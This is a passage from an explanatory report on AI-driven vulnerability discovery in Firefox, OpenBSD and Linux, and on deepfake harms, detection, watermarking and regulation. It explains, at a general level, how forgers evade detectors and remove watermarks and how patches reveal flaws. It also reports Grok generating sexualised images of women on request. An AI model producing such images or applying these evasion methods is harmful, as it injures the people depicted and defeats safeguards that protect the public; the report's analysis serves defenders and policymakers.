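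However, a developer may not need such exercises. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and attributes the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. If that is right, a laboratory that wants a model to program well can't keep the ability out simply by leaving security tasks out of its training.

Automatic checks miss some flaws. AddressSanitizer detects invalid uses of memory, but a program that lets someone skip the second login check, as in the criminal case of May 2026, may run without any error. To test for such a flaw, the agent needs a statement of who should be allowed to do what, and many programs have no such statement in writing. Anthropic concentrated on memory faults partly because they are easy to verify. Its results are therefore less informative about flaws in a program's logic.

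### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and OpenBSD

In April 2026 Anthropic compared how well two of its models could turn known flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, and Mozilla had patched them all in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in another 29 cases. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

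These exploits worked in a JavaScript shell, which runs the engine without the rest of the browser. A criminal would also have to get past the sandbox, a barrier that confines code from web pages. Mythos Preview did this in a separate case, using a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities.

In a second, much broader test, Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached level 3 only once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. Ten out of 7,000 is a low rate, but each entry point got only one run, and an attacker needs only one working flaw.

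The team also searched OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let anyone on the internet repeatedly crash a machine that accepts ordinary network connections. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have predicted which run would succeed, so the $20,000 total is a better guide to the cost of such a search.

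### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI ran a much larger search of the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026 and described it on 4 November in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The agents looked for flaws that allow local privilege escalation, which means getting from an account with limited rights to root, the account with full control of the machine. To use such a flaw, an attacker must already have some access, perhaps through a stolen password.

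*$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026) describes how AI agents searched the Linux kernel for flaws. Agents first selected 5,034 security-relevant places in the code that a user with limited rights can reach. These covered 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel. Within 12 hours, other agents had reported 2,308 suspected flaws. The next group wrote test programs and ran them in virtual machines with tools that detect memory errors. Within 30 hours, they had reproduced 1,724 of the flaws (74.7%). The agents lacked the time or the right conditions to reproduce some of the other 584, so those may still be real.

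The agents then tried to exploit the confirmed flaws on a common version of Linux with its standard protections on. They produced 291 demonstrations that leaked information and 1,169 exploits that gained root. Some of these exploits relied on variants of the same flaw, so OpenAI removed the duplicates and counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities with a working exploit, 55% of the number reproduced. The agents also drafted patches for these vulnerabilities. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), security researchers review each exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers. By the end of the ten-day study, 61 of the flaws had fixes in the main kernel code, partly through other people's independent work.

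The agents had picked the most promising 7% of the code, so multiplying 948 by fourteen would probably overestimate the number of such flaws in the whole kernel. Still, 948 is remarkable for a program that so many people study. The agents also used at least ten exploitation techniques that were new even to the outside experts OpenAI consulted, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). OpenAI withheld the technical details of these techniques.

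In an earlier run, 20 of 200 successful attacks reached root through a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to be testing. This exposed a problem with the checks, because gaining root shows that an agent exploited some flaw but not which one. OpenAI tightened the procedure after finding the error. A similar mistake could easily inflate the results of any pipeline that checks only the final outcome.

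The whole run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, the price OpenAI charges for use of its models. The cost per exploitable flaw is

$1,213,430 ÷ 948 ≈ $1,280

That price includes the searches that found nothing and the flaws that the agents couldn't exploit. Dividing the total by the 1,724 reproduced flaws instead gives about $704 each, which overstates the cost of finding and confirming a flaw because the total also covers the exploits and patches. OpenAI compared its costs with the prizes for similar flaws at hacking contests, which would value the 948 exploits at $18.9 million to $66.3 million, or roughly $20,000 to $70,000 each. But contests pay that much because such exploits have been scarce, and prices would surely fall if someone could offer hundreds at once.

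OpenAI had done a similar run in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, its general flagship model at the time. The October run used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of the newer GPT-6 Astra with extra training for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that both runs used the same harness, the software that gives the agents their tools and coordinates them.

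| | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws with a working exploit | 166 | 948 |
| Total cost | $513,690 | $1,213,430 |
| Cost per flaw | $3,095 | $1,280 |

The number of flaws rose 5.7 times, but OpenAI also spent 2.4 times as much. At July's cost per flaw, October's budget would have paid for about 392 flaws, so the newer model still found 2.4 times as many for the same money. This probably understates the improvement, because extra spending usually brings diminishing returns and the kernel had received three more months of fixes by October. However, OpenAI sets its own API prices, and a price change would alter the cost per flaw even if the model's abilities stayed the same. The spending total also leaves out the salaries of the people who built the pipeline and reviewed its output.

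### What the benchmark scores measure

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber the day after publishing the Linux results. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). ExploitGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley made with OpenAI and other laboratories, gives an agent a known vulnerability and tests whether it can write a working exploit. Because the test supplies the vulnerability, a model could score well and still be poor at finding flaws.

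ExploitBench also starts from a known flaw, but in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* rates it as harder than ExploitGym because the agent has to get past more protections. OpenAI also has an internal test of how well models find and report flaws. GPT-5.6 Cyber did worse on it than the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. The company thinks this was because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports, so a lower score doesn't always mean that a model found fewer flaws.

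*Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro in October 2026 and, according to Google, outperformed rival models on vulnerability benchmarks. In the original SEC-bench, agents start with known flaws in real open-source programs and must write either an input that triggers the flaw or a patch that removes it. Triggering a flaw is usually much easier than exploiting it, so we can't tell which model is better by comparing Gemini's 88.2% with GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% on ExploitGym. Google and OpenAI have limited these models to vetted users for now.

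Carlini and colleagues raise another weakness of tests built on known flaws. The model's training data may have included a description of the flaw, so the model could reproduce the answer without discovering it. Zero-days avoid this problem because no description of them has been published. GPT-6 Cyber helped find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity, which is better evidence that it can discover flaws than any of these scores.

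FrontierCyber, a set of challenges from the security company Irregular, also comes closer to real attacks. Each challenge requires a model to break into a current, commonly used system under controlled conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that success rates remained low. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol found, and each success cost about the same or slightly more with the newer model. The large improvement in the Linux search came one model generation later, but it was on a single program and used a harness built for the task, so it doesn't show that GPT-6 Cyber would improve as much on every kind of target.

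## What harm does synthetic video do, and how well can it be countered?

A deepfake can hurt the person it depicts as soon as someone sees it, whereas a software flaw can go unused for decades. The harm from deepfakes is hard to count because most of the available figures cover still images and much of the abuse happens in private messages. Sexual material is much better documented than fraud or political uses.

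### Sexual deepfakes of adults

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got its built-in chatbot, Grok, to sexualise photographs of women, and Grok posted the results in public. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives two estimates, drawing on the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The lower estimate is at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. For the higher one, the Center used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 Grok images and classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, which would be about 3 million of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made in all.

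*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) found a much lower rate using a stricter definition. It counted public conversations in which a user explicitly asked for non-consensual intimate imagery and Grok complied. Software flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations, and manual review confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the total. In 57 of those, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the Center counted images instead of conversations and included any sexualised depiction. The reviewers rejected 42% of the flagged conversations, which is a reason for caution about counts that rely heavily on software. The 3.05% could also be too low, because the reviewers checked only flagged conversations and the media in another 1,436 had disappeared.

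All of these figures are for still images. One of the few video counts is for MrDeepFakes, a website that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to a news article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The site shut down in 2025, but that doesn't seem to have ended the trade, judging by the title of *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026).

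More recent evidence about video comes from studies of demand. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined bounties, which are public requests with a reward for whoever fulfils them. Nearly half of all requests, and a majority of those for video, were for adult content, and people asked for deepfakes of about nine women for every man. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, with just under 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models examined in detail, 96% targeted women, including some Instagram users with few followers. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of images made, because each model can produce any number of them and many people never upload their models to a public site.

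These image models also matter for video. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) points out that a substantial share of AI videos online are made by creating a picture with an image generator and then animating it with a second tool.

Surveys suggest a different set of victims. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) reviews earlier research in which men, sexual minorities and young people were disproportionately likely to report that someone had created intimate images of them without consent. The two findings could both be right, because public collections contain many celebrities while surveys reach ordinary people. However, surveys miss victims who don't know that the images exist.

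### AI-made child abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that tracks down child sexual abuse material, identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before, according to the IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

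These totals imply that still images fell from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, and that video accounted for the whole increase. But the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-made still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, as bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) reports. That figure excludes video, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році вже* (2026), so it doesn't show whether video kept growing. The IWF counts only what its analysts see, so its totals are minimums, and some of the change from year to year may come from where the analysts looked.

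The press has reported a far larger number. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American reporting hotline, received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks these reports down.

| What the reports concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports from Amazon AI Services with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
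| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, without text prompts | 145,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but too little detail to say what | 133,000+ |
| Users who uploaded a file and tried to generate abuse material with text prompts | 30,000+ |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ |

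Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains what went wrong with the headline figure. NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for very different reasons. Amazon filed 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025 after scanning its AI training data for copies of known abuse images. None concerned AI-made material, and many were false matches because Amazon had set its scanner to flag even doubtful ones.

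The same box also misses cases. Companies marked just over 11,000 files as AI-made between 2023 and 2025, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 direct victims from 2024 and 2025, and in many of these cases the offender had direct access to the child. In Britain, a service that helps children get explicit images of themselves taken down had received 420 reports of faked or altered pictures by early October 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

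### Impersonation fraud

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, and the employee transferred about $25 million to the criminals. The case shows that video fraud can work against a large company, but we can't estimate how common such fraud is from one case.

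Official fraud totals are a poor measure of the harm done by synthetic video. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, but that figure includes scams that used ordinary emails, texts and phone calls. Many victims never learn whether the voice they heard was synthetic, and many others are too embarrassed to report the crime. Video probably accounts for a small share of the losses, because a cloned voice on the phone is cheaper than a live video call and often persuasive enough.

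### Political and wartime deception

Deepfakes of politicians and wars can reach large audiences. A fake video of war damage in the Israeli city of Haifa drew about 700,000 views, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, neither removed nor labelled it after users reported it (SiliconANGLE, *Meta told by Oversight Board better moderation is needed for AI-generated deepfakes*, 2026). But view counts don't measure how many people believed the video or acted differently because of it.

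There is good reason to doubt that political deepfakes have changed many votes. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases from elections around the world. Half had no deceptive intent, and included campaigns using AI to translate speeches or improve their production. In the other half, they argue, someone could have made a similar fake cheaply without AI. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger found that deepfakes convinced nearly half of a representative American sample that an invented scandal had happened, but text and audio versions worked about as well. This suggests that video adds little to the deception campaigns could already carry out by other means.

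These findings are limited because Kapoor and Narayanan's cases predate current models and the experiment used fakes that were crude by today's standards. The evidence also rules out large effects better than small ones, because no survey would detect a shift of a few thousand votes, which could decide a close election.

Votes are also an incomplete measure of the harm. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a deepfake of a Labour councillor in Scotland in which she appeared to excuse rape by refugees. The album containing it drew only about 5,000 views, far too few to affect national politics. But those viewers could include a large share of a local politician's constituents, and the same album named her and other women at a protest. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pamela San Martin of the Oversight Board, which reviews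 Meta's decisions about posts, says people increasingly use deepfakes "to harass and silence women".

### Calling real footage fake

As more people learn about deepfakes, it becomes easier for liars to dismiss genuine recordings as fake, an advantage that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing a bag from a White House window. President Trump told reporters that it was probably AI-generated, although the press office had already treated the footage as genuine and said a contractor was responsible.

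Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain support by calling true stories misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. This claim raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did when participants had read about the scandal, but had little effect when they had watched it on video.

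That is reassuring, but the researchers ran their experiments between 2020 and 2022, when hardly anyone could generate a convincing video from a written prompt. People presumably believed the video because they thought video was hard to fake. As they learn that faking it is easy, the liar's dividend could grow even if nobody makes another political deepfake.

### Automated detectors

A detector is usually a neural network trained on clips labelled as real or fake. It learns whatever separates the two groups, such as a blurred edge around a swapped face, lips that don't match the speech, or a faint pattern left by the generator's decoder. It gives each new clip a score, and the user sets the threshold above which a clip counts as fake.

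New generators leave different traces, so detectors trained on older fakes can miss their output. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge that Facebook ran in 2020, the best score was about 83% on the public test clips but only 65% on a hidden set. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real clip, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for a coin toss. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for still images than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

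Even a much more accurate detector would mistakenly flag many real videos on a large platform, because most uploads are real. If 1,000 of a million uploads are deepfakes, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of the fakes and 95% of the real videos would flag 950 deepfakes and 49,950 real videos.

- It catches 950 of the 1,000 deepfakes.
- It wrongly flags 5% of the other 999,000 clips, which is 49,950.
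- Of the 50,900 clips it flags, fewer than 2% are fake.

A platform could use such a detector to choose which clips people review first, but it couldn't safely delete everything the detector flagged. Detectors do add to human judgement, as Shykula and colleagues' test showed with LTX 2.3 clips.

A good detector can also help someone build a better forger. Call the detector's estimate that a video v is fake D(v), a number between 0 and 1. The forger adds this estimate to the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

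total loss = L + λ·D(v)

Here L is the generator's ordinary loss, and λ sets how much weight the forger gives to fooling the detector. Training then adjusts the generator's parameters to lower the detector's score. Generative adversarial networks, a common way of making synthetic images before diffusion models, work on this principle, training a generator and a detector against each other.

This method requires the detector's weights, because the training program has to calculate how each change to the video would affect the score. A forger who can only submit clips and read the verdict can use the slower method of submitting clips until one passes and publishing that one. If a detector catches 90% of the forger's clips and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 clips passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

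In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid attacked detectors of fake still images, both with and without access to the detector's weights. With full access, they cut one detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005 by making pixel changes too small to see. The detector then rated almost every fake as more genuine than the real pictures. Without access to its weights, they still reduced the AUC to 0.22. Publishing a detector therefore helps forgers as well as defenders, but keeping it private gives only partial protection.

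### Watermarks

A developer can also have the generator leave a deliberate trace. A simple invisible watermark makes some pixels very slightly brighter and others very slightly darker, following a secret pattern. Nobody can see the change in a single pixel, but a program that has the pattern can detect the watermark by averaging over all of them. If the watermark shifts brightness by 1 unit at a million positions, and the picture itself varies by about 50 units, the random part of the average shrinks to 50 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.05, so the watermark's signal of 1 is 20 times as large as the noise. This is why a good watermark can survive compression and modest cropping.

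A determined attacker can often remove an invisible watermark. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, added noise to watermarked pictures and had another model clean them up. This removed 93% to 99% of the watermarks from a scheme that had resisted older attacks, and the pictures looked almost the same afterwards. Visible marks are even easier to remove. Within days of OpenAI's release of its Sora 2 app in the autumn of 2025, several websites offered to erase the logo from its videos.

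Open weights create a more basic problem. If separate code adds the watermark after generation, the user can delete that code. A developer can instead train the watermark into the model's weights, but a user may be able to remove it with further training. A clip without a watermark could therefore be a real recording or a generated video whose maker avoided the watermark. An attacker might also copy a watermark onto genuine footage, making it easier to dismiss that footage as fake and so increasing the liar's dividend.

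### Provenance records

A provenance record helps honest people show where their material came from. When a camera or editing program saves a file, it calculates a short fingerprint of the contents and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one pixel alters the fingerprint, so any edit invalidates the old signature. An honest editor adds a new signed entry describing the change. Camera makers, news organisations and AI companies have agreed on a common format, C2PA.

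The cryptography is strong, but the record usually gets lost. Many platforms strip it when they process an upload, and a screen recording never contains it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with a provenance record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see this.

A valid signature can also mislead, because it proves only which device or program signed the file. A camera will sign footage of a screen playing a deepfake. In September 2025 a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon had to revoke the certificates it had issued for that model.

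These records would be most useful for new recordings by people who expect their footage to be disputed, such as war reporters. But most footage has no record, and it will probably be many years before viewers can treat a missing one as suspicious.

### What identification does for a victim

Detectors, watermarks and provenance records all help show whether a video is genuine. That can help the Scottish councillor, whose reputation depends on whether people think she said those words. It can also help a company that checks a video before transferring money.

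Identifying a video as AI-generated helps much less when the video is a sexual deepfake. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that doing so doesn't necessarily prevent the harm. A victim's colleagues may know the clip of her is fake and still pass it around. If the forger used a hosted model and left its watermark in, the watermark could show which company's model made the clip, and so where to complain. A provenance record would help only if the forger had altered a signed original, because she has no original to produce when the whole scene is synthetic. Beyond that, she mainly needs people to stop seeing the clip.

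### Removal and labelling

In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image or video shared without consent, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers deepfakes as well as real recordings, and the FTC (2026) has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty for platforms at $53,088 per violation, and people who post such images can face criminal penalties. Platforms must also have a clear process for requests and should let victims track their progress, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

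The National Law Review reports that the FTC recommends hashing to find copies. The platform calculates a fingerprint of the removed file and blocks later uploads that match it. Some hashes tolerate small changes such as compression, but heavy editing can prevent a match. A new clip of the same woman from the same model has a different hash, so she has to find it and complain again. Platforms also can't remove copies from private devices or from websites beyond the reach of American law.

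The Act covers only intimate imagery, so it would not have helped the councillor. The United States has no general federal requirement to label synthetic video. California's AI Transparency Act, due to take effect in August 2026, requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden marks in their output and offer a free tool for checking them.

EU law puts more weight on labels. The duties in Article 50 of the AI Act begin in August 2026. Companies that provide generators must mark synthetic output so that machines can recognise it, though legislators agreed to allow a few extra months for generators already on the market. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional, and the duty is lighter for evident satire and art. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to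 accept complaints about illegal content and decide on them in good time, but it sets no 48-hour limit for removal. The Oversight Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* notes that the EU has also agreed to prohibit AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery.

Rules that require labels on synthetic video work best on companies that would probably have complied anyway. A criminal who makes a fraudulent video on a home computer won't label it, so limiting the harm depends heavily on whether platforms act on user reports.

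Meta handled the councillor's case poorly. She and another user both reported the video, but no human at Meta reviewed it, even after both appealed. When the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rule and needed no AI label. The Board overturned that decision on 17 September 2026, about ten months after the post. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), a majority ordered removal because the video accused refugees as a group of sexual crimes, which violated Meta's rules on hateful conduct. Without that accusation, most members would have left the video up with a "High Risk AI" label. Meta's bullying rules didn't help the councillor, because they give public figures less protection than private people.

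So the Board did not find that attributing invented words to a politician is enough to require removal. A fake video of her promising to double local taxes might well have stayed online. One minority thought that even this video should stay up, since it was political speech aimed at her supposed views. Another minority thought the harm was serious enough to justify removing it as misinformation, given how seldom Meta applies its labels.

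On the same day, the Board ruled on an altered news interview with a young Muslim woman who campaigns for better education about menstrual health. The fake showed her exercising in a ridiculous way and giving health advice while eating junk food. It was one of a series of fakes mocking her, some of which had drawn tens of millions of views, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security*. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company's rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults did not cover invented conduct. The Board found the video was bullying and ordered Meta to remove it.

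The Board called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". In March, after the Haifa case, it had already told the company to write separate rules for AI-generated content (Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*). In September it asked Meta to use the "High Risk AI" label more widely, show labelled videos lower in users' feeds and extend the manipulated-imagery rule to invented words and actions. Fact-checkers had made a similar complaint about an AI-generated video of the politician Péter Magyar during Hungary's 2026 election campaign. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2026) argued that Meta should label anything with a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. Meta must follow the Board's orders about individual posts but not its recommendations.

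The Board also wants tougher penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI videos. Their effect would depend on how concentrated the posting is. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) found that a fifth of the YouTube channels it studied had posted 75% of the deepfakes, so suspending those channels could have removed most of the supply there. On the Chinese site Bilibili, over 90% of the channels had posted only one or two deepfakes, so a penalty for repeat offenders would have missed nearly all of them.

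## Do attackers or defenders gain more from automated vulnerability finding?

A software maker only has to fix a vulnerability once, whereas a woman depicted in a deepfake may have to report every new copy of it. Once people install the patch, nobody can use the vulnerability against them. However, defenders have to fix the flaw and get the patch installed before anyone is safer, while an attacker needs only the flaw and a working exploit. So far, defenders seem to have gained more where the software maker has paid staff and automatic updates. Volunteer maintainers are struggling to keep up with vulnerability reports, and publishing a flaw in a device that nobody will ever update mostly helps attackers.

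### From discovery to installation

Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that an attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificates that devices check to confirm a website is genuine. A fake banking site would then have looked legitimate. A patch now exists, but each device stays exposed until someone installs it. A flaw like this goes through five stages, and an attacker has different opportunities at each.

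| Stage | What defenders do | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The finder confirms the flaw in private | Attack only after finding the same flaw independently |
| Report | The maintainer checks the report and judges how serious it is | The same, or steal the report |
| Patch | The maintainer writes and tests a fix | Read the fix as soon as it enters an open-source project's public code |
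| Release | The maker publishes a new version and a warning | Compare the old and new versions to work out the flaw |
| Installation | Each user updates | Attack anyone who hasn't updated |

Anthropic says severe flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after the patch if the software's maker finishes one sooner. The delay gives users time to update.

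A patch reveals much about the vulnerability it fixes, even if the finder publishes nothing. In the earlier example, a program sets aside memory for a 64-letter name and never checks the length. The patch might add a single line that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the two versions can see that line and infer that the old version mishandles long names, without searching the millions of lines of code that the original finder may have searched. If a company keeps its source code secret, attackers can compare the compiled programs instead, which takes more skill.

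Anthropic's Firefox experiment tested this part of an attacker's work by having Mythos Preview write exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already patched. Linux Stans' *AI just found another Linux zero day* argues that AI can now turn a published fix into an exploit before Linux distributors, which package Linux for users, can send out the update. This is plausible, but the article offers no measurements.

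Attackers can sometimes exploit a flaw months after the vendor releases a patch. Microsoft patched a serious Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry worm used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

### How soon attacks follow publication

*State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, a report by the security company VulnCheck, found that attackers exploited roughly 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. If AI had greatly sped up the writing of exploits, this number should have risen.

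Many attacks use much older flaws. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) counts 884 vulnerabilities whose exploitation first came to light in 2025. CyberScoop reports that 422 of them were published that year. The other 462 (52%) were older, so many victims had probably had plenty of time to install a patch.

These counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed. A spy who uses a zero-day carefully against a few targets may stay hidden for years, while a criminal who attacks thousands of companies is soon noticed. The 2026 figures also stop in June, before OpenAI's two large searches of the Linux kernel, so they show only that AI had not caused a visible rush of early attacks by then.

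### Twice as many recorded flaws

Most publicly known vulnerabilities are listed in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Tenable's *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything* reports 48,448 CVEs for 2025 and a forecast of 59,000 for 2026. By mid-2026, the forecasting team at FIRST, an association of security response teams, expected about 66,000, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The actual total passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, though FIRST also points to changes in how people report flaws.

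According to Clubic, the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. A steady share sounds reassuring, but if the total doubles, so does the number of flaws that attackers use:

- 1.4% of 48,448 is about 680
- 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400

Defenders also have to pick those 1,400 out of 98,600 others, and nobody can tell in advance exactly which ones attackers will choose.

However, VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts the share at 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The 1.4% represents 495 vulnerabilities, which implies that the catalogue grew by about 35,000 in those six months. At a rate of 1.9%, attackers would have exploited about 670. The 495 is only 12% above the half-year average for 2025, when the full-year total was 884, so known exploitation grew much more slowly than the catalogue.

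It's too early to conclude that attacks have surged. If 1.4% also held from July to mid-November, attackers must have started exploiting about 900 more vulnerabilities in those four and a half months, up from 495 in the previous six months. But the percentage given in November may just repeat the figure for the first half of the year.

The percentage is also a poor measure of danger. VulnCheck divides the number of newly exploited flaws, whatever their age, by the number of newly published ones. If researchers used AI to find and publish 50,000 harmless flaws, the percentage would fall, but no one would be safer. Flaws also exist before anyone publishes them. Many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, according to Anthropic, so users had been exposed all along.

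### AI in real attacks

VulnCheck also counted vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 (1.3%), about the same rate as for other vulnerabilities. One apparent example is a vulnerability in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between business systems. *The First CVE Wave* (2026) reports that it is on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities.

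The rate is even lower for flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 CVE numbers to the company and finds that attackers have exploited two. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But at a rate of 1.3% we would expect only about six, and many of these flaws have been public for only a few months. The difference between two and six is too small to show that these flaws are less useful to attackers.

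These figures cover flaws that someone, in most cases presumably a defender, found with AI. Criminals could then have read about those flaws like everyone else, so the figures don't measure how often attackers use AI themselves. Evidence that criminals used AI is much rarer, and the clearest case is still the criminal group's two-factor exploit from May 2026.

AI has also produced a lot of faulty public exploit code. In 2025 VulnCheck tracked over 14,400 public exploits for about 10,480 vulnerabilities, a rise of 16.5% in a year. According to Hackread's *The Deadly 1%*, much of the increase was AI-generated code that often didn't work. Defenders still lose time on this code because they use public exploits to help decide which patches to install first.

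There may be many more cases than the record shows, because an investigator who finds an exploit on a hacked server often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. On the other hand, a criminal who can get in with a stolen password has little reason to pay for a search for new flaws. The record suggests that AI has added to attackers' tools but hasn't yet changed how most attackers work. Cheaper and more capable models could change that quickly.

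### Repairs by companies

Large software makers have responded quickly. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws that month, more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft credits language models for the volume. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

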